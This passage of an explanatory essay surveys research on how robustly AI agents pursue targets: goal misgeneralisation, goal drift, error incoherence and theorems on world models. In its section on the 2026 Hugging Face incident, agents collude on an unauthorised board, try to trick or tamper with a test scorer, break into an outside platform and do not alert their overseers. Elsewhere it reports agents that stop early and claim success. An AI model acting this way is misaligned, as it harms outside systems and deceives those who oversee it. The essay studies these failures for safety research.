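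A general measure of goal-directedness doesn't detect goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues applied the calculation that Orseau and colleagues use to tell agents from devices to artificial policies in a small grid. A policy that went to the goal wherever it was and a policy that always went to the goal's old position each had a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent. A policy that followed only one path, and moved at random until it reached that path, had a probability of 0.07. The calculation correctly identified the policy with the wrong goal as goal-directed, but the probability didn't show that the goal was wrong.

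The delivery robots have an equivalent. Suppose a third robot plans its route but always takes parcels to the corner where the shelves used to be. Its scores, again illustrative, depend on which target the tester has in mind:

| Environment | Target: the parcel point | Target: the old corner |
|---|---|---|
| usual building | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| blocked corridor | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| moved start | 0.85 | 0.85 |
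| moved parcel point | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| equal-weight average | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| worst case | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Only moving the parcel point shows that this robot is very robust, but towards the wrong place.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system was also capable of the intended task in the new environment, roughly meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would have made it do the task. Otherwise the problem may just be a lack of ability.

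An agent that keeps its abilities in a new environment can do worse than one that loses them, as one of Shah and colleagues' examples shows. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it shared the world with an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and went on losing points, even though it could observe the losses. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck or moving at random usually earned a score of 0 or 1, which was much better than the score for following the wrong partner.

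An agent can also cause the distribution shift itself. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid, where it earned points for collecting apples and lost them when monsters caught it. It could also collect shields, which earned nothing but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. The training runs lasted only 25 steps, and there were almost always monsters around. When tested in runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in runs of 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters and didn't make this mistake. An environment class should therefore include the situations that an agent's own success creates.

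Goal misgeneralisation also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early large language model, ten examples of asking the user for the values of two unknown numbers and then using them to work out a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need to know" and "always ask something first".

These experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used systems much weaker than current ones. They show that training can leave an agent's target undetermined, but they can't show how often this happens in today's agents.

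### What a definition has to state

A target and an environment class are only part of what a claim of robustness needs. To make a claim that others can check, one has to state:

- the target, precisely enough to separate it from alternatives such as "the old corner", and the time allowed for reaching it
- the environments, including any attempts at correction, and how the testers weighted or sampled them
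- what counts as part of the agent, when the perturbations happen, and whether the agent can learn about them first
- the baseline
- the rule for combining the results, with any threshold or scale of perturbation size.

For the planning robot, a complete claim might be: "In four versions of this building, without practice in the changed versions, the robot gets the parcel to the parcel point before closing time with an average probability of 0.85 and at least 0.80 in each, compared with 0.05 for random turning." Publishing the result for each environment would be better still, because readers could then apply their own weights.

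The right rule depends on why someone is measuring robustness. An owner who relies on the planning robot has good reason to look at its worst case. But the worst case can falsely reassure someone worried about a misaligned agent. If an agent evades correction in only one of four environments, its worst-case score for evading correction is 0, even though the environment where it succeeds matters most.

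## How robustly do today's AI agents pursue targets?

Most tests of AI agents give the agent a target in its instructions, change one or two things about its surroundings and count its successes. A low count may mean that the agent pursues the target weakly, lacks the ability to reach it or misread the instructions. The most informative tests from 2025 and 2026 are designed to separate these explanations.

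### Unwilling or unable?

Everitt and colleagues measure this by dividing a model's improvement over random choice by the improvement that its measured abilities would allow. Suppose two models each build two-block towers that average 16 cm, where random choice would average 15 cm. One model is bad at measuring blocks. Even if it always picked the two blocks it judged tallest, its towers would average only 16.2 cm, so its score is 1 ÷ 1.2, or 0.83. The other model is better at measuring and could average 17.4 cm by the same method, so its score is 1 ÷ 2.4, or 0.42. The first model scores higher, although its towers are no taller, because it comes closer to the best it can do.

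The tests take place in Blocksworld, a text simulation in which the model writes an action, such as measuring or stacking a block, and the program replies with the result. There are three, four or five blocks and four main tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | estimating heights |
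| Cognitive Effort | divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | listing possible divisions, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | do the same, then build the towers | the same three, plus building given towers |
| Combined | do the same without knowing the heights in advance | all of the above |

In Information Gathering, most of the effort is spent repeating measurements. Each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. If two blocks are 9 cm and 8.5 cm tall, a single reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 34% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each reduces this to about 11%.

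Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, which lowered their scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

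Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. This drop may occur because models get worse as a conversation grows longer. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length doesn't fully explain the drop.

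Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at Information Gathering when told to "really go for it", and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, its results stayed well below what its measured abilities allowed. Developers may also have trained these models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking dozens of readings. A low score shows that a model pursues the target in the prompt weakly, but the model may also be pursuing other targets.

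The score is less informative about robustness. In Plan and Execute, the program replaces 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The score compares each model with its own ability, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash got very high scores even though no model did this task perfectly.

The results are also old, and OpenAI has since moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 and later models. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting, because they kept making up the simulation's replies, but developers now build most agents on such models.

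### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues examined a single agent much more closely. It ran on GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The agent saw a text map of a grid and chose one move at a time, with instructions to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. There were ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and the agent tried each grid ten times. The table gives the share of its moves that were the best available:

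| Grid size | Best moves | Wall density | Best moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 0 (open) | 100% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| | | 1 (maze) | 66.6% |

This decline could reflect limited ability, because larger and denser grids are harder. Rotating or mirroring a grid, which doesn't change its difficulty, didn't affect the agent. When a locked door blocked its route, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were the best available.

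Keys also distracted the agent when there was no door. In another test, Arghal and colleagues built grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without it, a difference that could well be due to chance. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. But the prompt for these grids also explained at length how keys open doors, which may have helped draw the agent to the key.

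The agent did much worse when it couldn't see the whole grid. In trials where fog covered each square until the agent came near, it backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes except for walking into walls. Arghal and colleagues attribute these mistakes to a lack of training on similar problems, and they left these grids out of the main study. The agent's robustness to rotation therefore applies only to environments it can see in full, which are rare in real tasks.

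Arghal and colleagues also studied the model with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. They used one probe to reconstruct the map from the activity just before the model began to reason. It identified roughly 70–75% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even on the largest grids, but it located walls much less precisely.

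They then checked whether the agent's wrong moves would have been right on this reconstructed map, and on average 58% were. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is a promising way to separate the two, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one (87% against 83%). In open areas, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a mistaken move can easily match an inaccurate map by chance. The fit improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as right.

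Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once from the model's activity. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the model's activity contains some information about its route in advance, but little about moves more than a few steps ahead. Although reasoning made the next move easier to predict, it made the map harder to read from the model's activity.

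A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues copied internal activity from one run into another where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Copying it into a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, while copying it into all the layers at once always did. The information that guides the agent therefore seems to be spread across the network, which makes it hard to find a single part that holds the goal.

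### Short tests and long jobs

Long tasks are expensive to run, so simple tests of persistence could be useful if they predicted how agents do on them. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), Brown, Du Toit and colleagues designed short artificial tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They compared the results with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software. One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. Results on one test that takes about ten steps correlated strongly with results on tests that take hundreds.

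These results fit Soares's prediction that ability at long tasks is correlated with robust pursuit of outcomes, but they don't establish it. A generally better model will probably do better on both kinds of test, so the correlation may reflect overall ability. The predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had wide margins of error. Comparing models that are equally good at single steps but differ in persistence would be more informative.

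By late 2026 developers were giving agents much longer jobs. *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) introduces 69 programming tasks of 5 to 15 steps each. Every step after the first builds on code the agent wrote or changed. Nine leading models each tried every task four times. They often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole task.

Compounding errors explain part of this. If steps are independent, an agent that passes each one with probability 0.9 will pass ten in a row only 35% of the time, and fifteen only 21% of the time. So an agent can fail most long tasks even if it never gives up. The way the agents failed is more informative, because they often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. An agent that robustly pursued working code would look for evidence that the code didn't work. Stopping early suggests that these agents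 were aiming at something easier, such as code that looked finished, although some may have been unable to find their mistakes.

### Goal drift

An agent can also start a long task with the right target and gradually abandon it, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They prompted each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. During 30 simulated quarters, news articles and emails from staff and investors pushed the model towards the other goal without telling it to switch.

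The drift score is how far the share of money invested according to the goal falls below its level in a run without pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift fell significantly when the prompt specified that this was the model's only goal.

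Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two most capable of the four models, drifted furthest from the plain profit goal. They may have been trying to work out what people wanted, since a fund manager who keeps hearing that investors care about emissions might reasonably conclude that the original instruction was incomplete. Scores under the plain prompt therefore don't distinguish this from losing the target.

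A harder version removes some of this ambiguity. Under its prompt, the model had to maximise profit until the fund met a set condition, then minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when the profit phase lasted just 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the profit phase lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens. Models drifted mostly by failing to sell stocks they already held.

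Arike and colleagues tested two explanations for the drift. The first was that the prompt lost its influence because it was so far back in the conversation. If so, a long meaningless message should have the same effect as the profit phase, but when they inserted a message that repeated one token thousands of times, most drift scores were much lower. The second was that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as rats repeat a practised turn after long training. When the researchers replaced the model's own replies during the profit phase with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern, but most of the correlations behind this evidence weren't statistically significant.

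Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a clear prompt, all the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. Other models often identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. In one test, they invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

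The models were thus robust in environments where their own record was clean, but often lost that robustness when it was not. The second kind of environment is common in practice because agents often continue work that other agents began.

Menon and colleagues also replaced the goal in the system prompt partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched to the new one. Sticking with the old goal counts as robustness if that goal is the target, but as drift if the new goal is. This conflict is more direct in tests of how agents respond to shutdown.

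*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) also uses "goal drift" for cases where an agent pursues one part of a task at the expense of the whole task. Its example is a team in which one agent verifies the others' answers. If that agent accepts only answers that are beyond doubt, the team may never finish. The verifier pursues its own target very steadily, so measuring only its persistence would miss the problem.

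### Wrong goals or inconsistent errors?

An agent that misses its target may be steadily pursuing a different one, or it may be making errors that lead nowhere in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these by running a model on the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ from each other. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

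Suppose a robot always leaves parcels 3 metres to the right of the parcel point. Its squared bias is 9, its variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0. A robot that leaves half its parcels 3 metres to the left and half 3 metres to the right has the same total error, but its average position is correct, so all of the error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1. If a robot leaves half its parcels 1 metre and half 5 metres to the right, its squared bias is 9, its variance is 4 and its error-incoherence is 4 ÷ 13, or 0.31.

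Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent, and possibly less so. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

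The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. The measure is a ratio, so a model that almost never errs can still be highly "incoherent" if its few errors are scattered. In the comments, members of the research team who defended the paper agreed that the word had caused confusion and that they had overstated the implications in some of their writing. They still maintained that scattered errors are safer, because the effects of a wrong goal are less likely to accumulate if the goal changes from one run to the next. That is a fair point about separate runs, but it doesn't help much if a single run can do serious damage.

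*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the main result. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long one can support several. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them.

The study has a further limit that matters more for the argument about misaligned agents. Its tasks have known correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched those tasks well. They warn that bias could come to dominate as a model improves if developers train it on a badly specified objective. Developers train on such an objective when they reward an agent for whatever an automatic scorer accepts.

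### What the Hugging Face agents pursued

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must exploit a flaw in a program and obtain a secret code called a flag. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and two staff members of the evaluation group METR spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in a post of the same name.

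The agents seem to have been trying to get the test to record a pass. One agent decided that its task had no legitimate solution and set up an unauthorised message board, which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used to help each other cheat. They soon had a general method for producing flags, and could have stopped there if the flag itself had been their target. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating, and they spent days trying to find out how it worked and how to make their results look legitimate. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn about the scorer so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

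Just over a year before this incident, Gemini 1.5 Pro had built its tower after taking a single reading of each block. The agents in the incident worked around an apparently impossible task, their isolation from each other and a check that didn't exist. The agent that started the board also passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, so the work could continue after its own run ended.

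Their exact target is less clear. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could see how the scorer reacted, which doesn't fit the target "a pass for this agent". They may have been aiming at passes for the group. They may also have had little to lose, since some agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a flag.

The agents' pursuit of a pass had limits. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that many recognised that hacking real companies was outside their assignment, though most continued. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused on ethical grounds to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems but kept using its unauthorised access. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. According to Greenblatt, however, the agents rarely seemed motivated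 to deceive people, and most of their deception was aimed at the automatic scorer.

Instructions and circumstances explain some of this behaviour. Agents in ExploitGym are told to hack, and a commenter on *Brief independent investigation* points out that, by METR's estimate, roughly 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents also influenced each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The attack looks like a case of bias rather than variance in Hägele and colleagues' terms, since hundreds of agents failed in the same direction. But their measure assumes separate attempts, and the roughly 700 agents read the same message board, so their attempts were far from independent.

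The incident is also weak evidence about the AI products people use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release, which the investigators call the "highly-persistent internal model". They estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. The transcripts show the agents' behaviour in only one situation. The investigators had no access to the prototype, so they couldn't repeat the test to see how much that behaviour would change with solvable tasks, without the message board or with an explicit ban on attacking outside systems.

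## What must be inside a system that behaves this way?

The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack show what one prototype did in one test. They would be better evidence of how it behaves elsewhere if only certain kinds of mechanism could produce robust goal-directed behaviour. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, which is roughly a model of the world, a goal, and a search for actions that the model predicts will achieve the goal. Garrabrant wanted to derive from behaviour the kind of condition on a system's parts that Nagel included in his definition of goal-seeking. The wiki page *Agent structure problem* calls the idea that such behaviour implies such an architecture a "pre-formal conjecture".

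### The giant lookup table

The robot with the enormous table of moves looks like a counterexample, because it matches the planning robot inside its building without planning anything. Its table already needs billions of entries when each move depends only on the current state of the building. If the right move may depend on everything the robot has seen so far, the table needs an entry for every possible sequence of observations. Suppose the robot observes at each junction which of three directions are open. That gives 2³ = 8 possible observations, and if they can occur in any order, the number of sequences grows like this:

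| Junctions passed | Entries needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | about 1 billion |
| 100 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could store the last of these tables.

This rules out tables for large environment classes and long tasks, but not for small ones. Garrabrant has another reason not to count a table as a counterexample: someone may need a planner to fill it in. The longer version of Garrabrant's conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, its causal history, or whatever process brought the program to our attention.

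A commenter on John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) suggests a harder case, a virus that spreads through a large population and leaves everyone coughing. The virus plans nothing, and it is debatable whether the evolution that shaped it counts as agent-like. Allowing for causal history also makes the conjecture less useful for predicting behaviour, because the planner that filled the table is no longer there to deal with a flooded floor.

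### Limiting the length of the description

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair tries to turn the question into something provable. Altair imagines running every policy in every environment of some class and discarding the policies that perform badly overall. The environments have to be varied, because if they were all mazes without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" would solve every one, and nobody would call that rule an agent.

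A big enough table would still survive, so Altair also limits the length of a policy's description. A table stores each response separately, which makes it about the longest way to describe a given behaviour. Under the limit, a policy can match the table's performance only if it compresses the responses into something shorter. The limit can't be too strict, because a ten-line program can do only so much, so it has to leave room for at least one real agent. Altair hopes for a result of this form:

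amount of agent structure ≥ *f*(running time, shortfall from ideal performance, length limit)

Someone who knew an AI model's size, running time and performance could then calculate the minimum amount of agent structure it must have. The inequality is trivially true if *f* is always 0. Ideally, *f* would approach its maximum as policies ran longer, came closer to ideal performance and had shorter descriptions.

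Altair doesn't yet call this a conjecture, because most of its terms, including "agent structure", still lack definitions. Some policies might perform perfectly without any agent structure, and Altair would find a proof of that just as exciting as a proof of the original claim. The length limit rules out tables but not the left-wall rule, which is shorter than any planner, so the variety of the environments has to rule that out.

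Altair's working idea of agent structure combines three things that can occur separately:

- A system can model the world. A weather forecasting program does this without having a target.
- A system can represent a target. A thermostat's dial stores a temperature, but the thermostat has no model of the room.
- A system can search over actions. A program that tries one combination after another on a lock does this without a model of the lock.

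Most of the theorems about what capable systems must contain concern models of the world.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome under control, as a thermostat does with temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) announced a proof that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible has the same structure as the system it regulates. Designing such a regulator would then require making a model of the system.

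Their mathematics shows much less, as Wentworth explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The proof assumes that the regulator can already see the system's exact state. It shows that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. By this standard, a robot that always turns left could count as a model of its building.

Wentworth adds conditions under which a regulator must store a real model. Suppose a robot looks round the building in the morning and learns only in the afternoon where the parcel must go. It must therefore remember everything that could matter for any address. Suppose also that it stores as little as it can while still making the best possible decisions, and that the possible tasks are varied enough for any difference in its beliefs to affect at least one of them. Wentworth proves that its memory must then match the probabilities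 that an ideal reasoner would assign to the states of the building after seeing the same things.

This explains why varied tasks encourage a system to build a model, but real systems rarely meet the storage condition. A robot with plenty of memory could keep the whole morning's video and work out what it needed in the afternoon. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* also concerns regulators that make optimal decisions. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* relaxes a different assumption of the original theorem by letting chance affect the outcome.

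Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop the extra conditions and accept a weaker conclusion. They prove that if a system can keep itself and its surroundings in a desired set of states, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about those surroundings and updating them in response to its senses. Even a doorstop can be interpreted as believing that the door is in one of the states from which it will stay open, though this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. Success at regulation therefore guarantees only a model that may be trivial, and any stronger conclusion requires stronger assumptions about what the system can do.

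### Many environments and causal models

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) concludes that an agent that succeeds under a wide range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model describes which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, and can predict what happens when someone interferes with one of them.

The agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem makes a decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on the state of the environment. The decision doesn't change the environment. Experimenters can change any variable in the environment, as long as the change doesn't depend on other variables, and can choose between several such changes at random. They tell the agent what they changed. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. Richens and Everitt also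 assume that the best decision depends on the environment, and that whoever studies the agent knows its utility function.

If the agent has no regret under any of these shifts, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility. This holds for almost all environments, the exceptions being ones with finely tuned probabilities. If the regret is at most δ, then

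error in each probability ≤ γ(δ)

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. With some regret, the reconstruction may also miss weak causal links.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose rain sometimes leaks through the roof and wets the main corridor, and we want to know how likely this is when it rains. Call this probability *p*. A robot has to choose between the main corridor, which is worth 1 if dry and 0 if wet, and a back corridor that is always worth 0.6. We tell the robot that it will rain with probability *q* and that otherwise someone will keep the main corridor dry. The main corridor then has an expected utility of 1 − *qp*, so the robot should switch to the back corridor once *qp* reaches 0.4. If we raise *q* gradually and the robot switches at 0.5, then

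*p* = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

We have learned how leaky the roof is only by watching which way the robot goes. If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.04, it may switch anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, so our estimate of the leakiness could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. Halving the regret roughly halves the error. The full proof repeats this kind of calculation along each chain of causes that leads to the utility.

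This is hard to apply to real systems mainly because it requires so much of the agent. The agent must cope with every such change to every relevant variable, and no AI system is known to come close. It also receives a description of each change. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* (2024) objects that real agents have to find out about changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt answer that adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one, so an agent that can adapt to unknown changes must have learned the model too. Their reasoning is valid, but it makes the assumption even more demanding, because a robot that can't see the roof can't tell what *q* is.

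Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts will still yield some causal knowledge, though the theorem doesn't show how much. The theorem also excludes agents whose actions change the things they care about, such as a robot that moves a parcel. Richens and Everitt think this restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

### Many goals and world models

A later theorem, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), does cover agents that act on the world. Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They use "world model" to mean an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability of each possible next state. Some other researchers use the term for a representation of the environment's present state alone.

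They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent always responds to the same goal and history with the same action. A goal can consist of up to *n* sub-goals in a row, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its actions can then estimate the true probability P of any transition, with

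error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 when *n* is 10, 0.07 when *n* is 100 and 0.02 when *n* is 1,000. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model.

The proof again uses a switch in the robot's choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. We give the robot a choice between two goals. One is to press the left button and then have the door open at most *r* times in 10 pushes. The other is to press the right button and then have it open more than *r* times. The robot's first press shows which goal it is pursuing. If *r* is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a probability of 0.65. If *r* is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a probability of 0.62. A robot that always makes the better choice will switch from the right button to the left when *r* reaches 7, which suggests that the door opens about 70% of the time.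 A door that opened on 65% of pushes would produce the same switch, but we could tell the two doors apart by using 100 pushes instead of 10.

Richens and colleagues also prove that one can't recover even a rough model of the environment from the behaviour of agents that are optimal only for goals about the next state. In an experiment with agents in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the method for recovering a model worked better than the theorem guarantees. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models' average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

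Two extensions relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents to choose at random and to see only part of their environment. For such agents, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two goals by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals, and shows that agents with partial information need a memory that works like a set of beliefs. Nayebi stresses that an agent must have only the structure that its tasks test. We also can't generally recover what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

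Cifuentes also points out that, in the proof, an agent with unlimited time can choose the right button and then move at random, because it will eventually reach the door often enough. Only the first move requires thought, so the goals test whether the agent knows the odds but hardly test whether it can steer. This suggests the most serious objection to applying the proof to real systems, which is that success at ordinary tasks doesn't show that an agent meets the theorem's assumption. An agent that is excellent at delivering parcels or writing software may never have learned to compare "at most 6" with "more than 6".

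An agent that robustly pursues a single target may not meet the assumption either. The thermostat, for example, can only accept a temperature as its goal. The 2024 theorem is closer to robust goal-directed behaviour, because it keeps the utility function fixed and varies the environment. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. But in the 2024 theorem the agent's decisions can't affect the environment, so neither theorem quite covers an agent that brings about one outcome in many environments.

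### Does the system use its model?

Both theorems support the claim that a capable system models the world, but only in the sense that someone could extract a model from its behaviour. Suppose a robot answered every question about the sticky door from a table. It would switch at the right point, so we could extract the same model from it, even though it contains only stored answers. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show an agent uses the model to plan. *An Illustrated Summary* therefore considers the term "world model" misleading. It compares the 2024 result to the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which lets an observer construct a utility function from someone's bets without showing that the person has one in their head.

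Neither theorem shows that the system represents a target, because both take the target as given. Richens and colleagues explain this by comparing three kinds of calculation. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their method infers the world model from a policy and a goal.

They suggest using the method to make highly capable agents safer, since people could extract an agent's knowledge of the world and use it to check the agent's plans. But people may be wrong about a misaligned agent's goal. If the robot that avoids wet corridors actually values the back corridor at 0.5, it will switch at *q* = 0.625. Someone who assumes a value of 0.6 will estimate the chance of a leak at 0.64, although the robot is acting on a chance of 0.8.

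The theorems don't show that the system searches over actions either. The best argument for search is still that a system can't store a response to every obstacle in advance.

### Changing a representation

Researchers can get more direct evidence by changing something inside a network and watching what it does next. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's internal activity contained a representation of the board. When the researchers altered it, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training. This shows that the network used the representation, which the theorems do not prove. But the researchers altered a representation of the world, not of a target the network was pursuing.

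Arghal and colleagues came closer to changing a target when they copied internal activity between runs of their grid agent. Copying every layer redirected the agent, but copying just one did not. Copying every layer replaces nearly everything the network has computed about the grid, much like showing the agent a different map. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the network stores its target separately from its other information about the grid.

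*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests based on interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". It applies the same framework to simple physical systems, living things and AI, including language models, and sets out a research programme for measuring, locating and controlling goal representations.

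The delivery robots illustrate such a test. If someone changes the parcel point's entry in the planning robot's directory, the robot should head for the new place from any starting point and find a way round any barrier. Changing one entry in the other robot's table alters only one move. In a convincing experiment on a neural network, researchers would likewise make one small change and then test the network in many situations, including some they hadn't used to find the representation. If only the network's next move changed, they might have found a stored response rather than a target.

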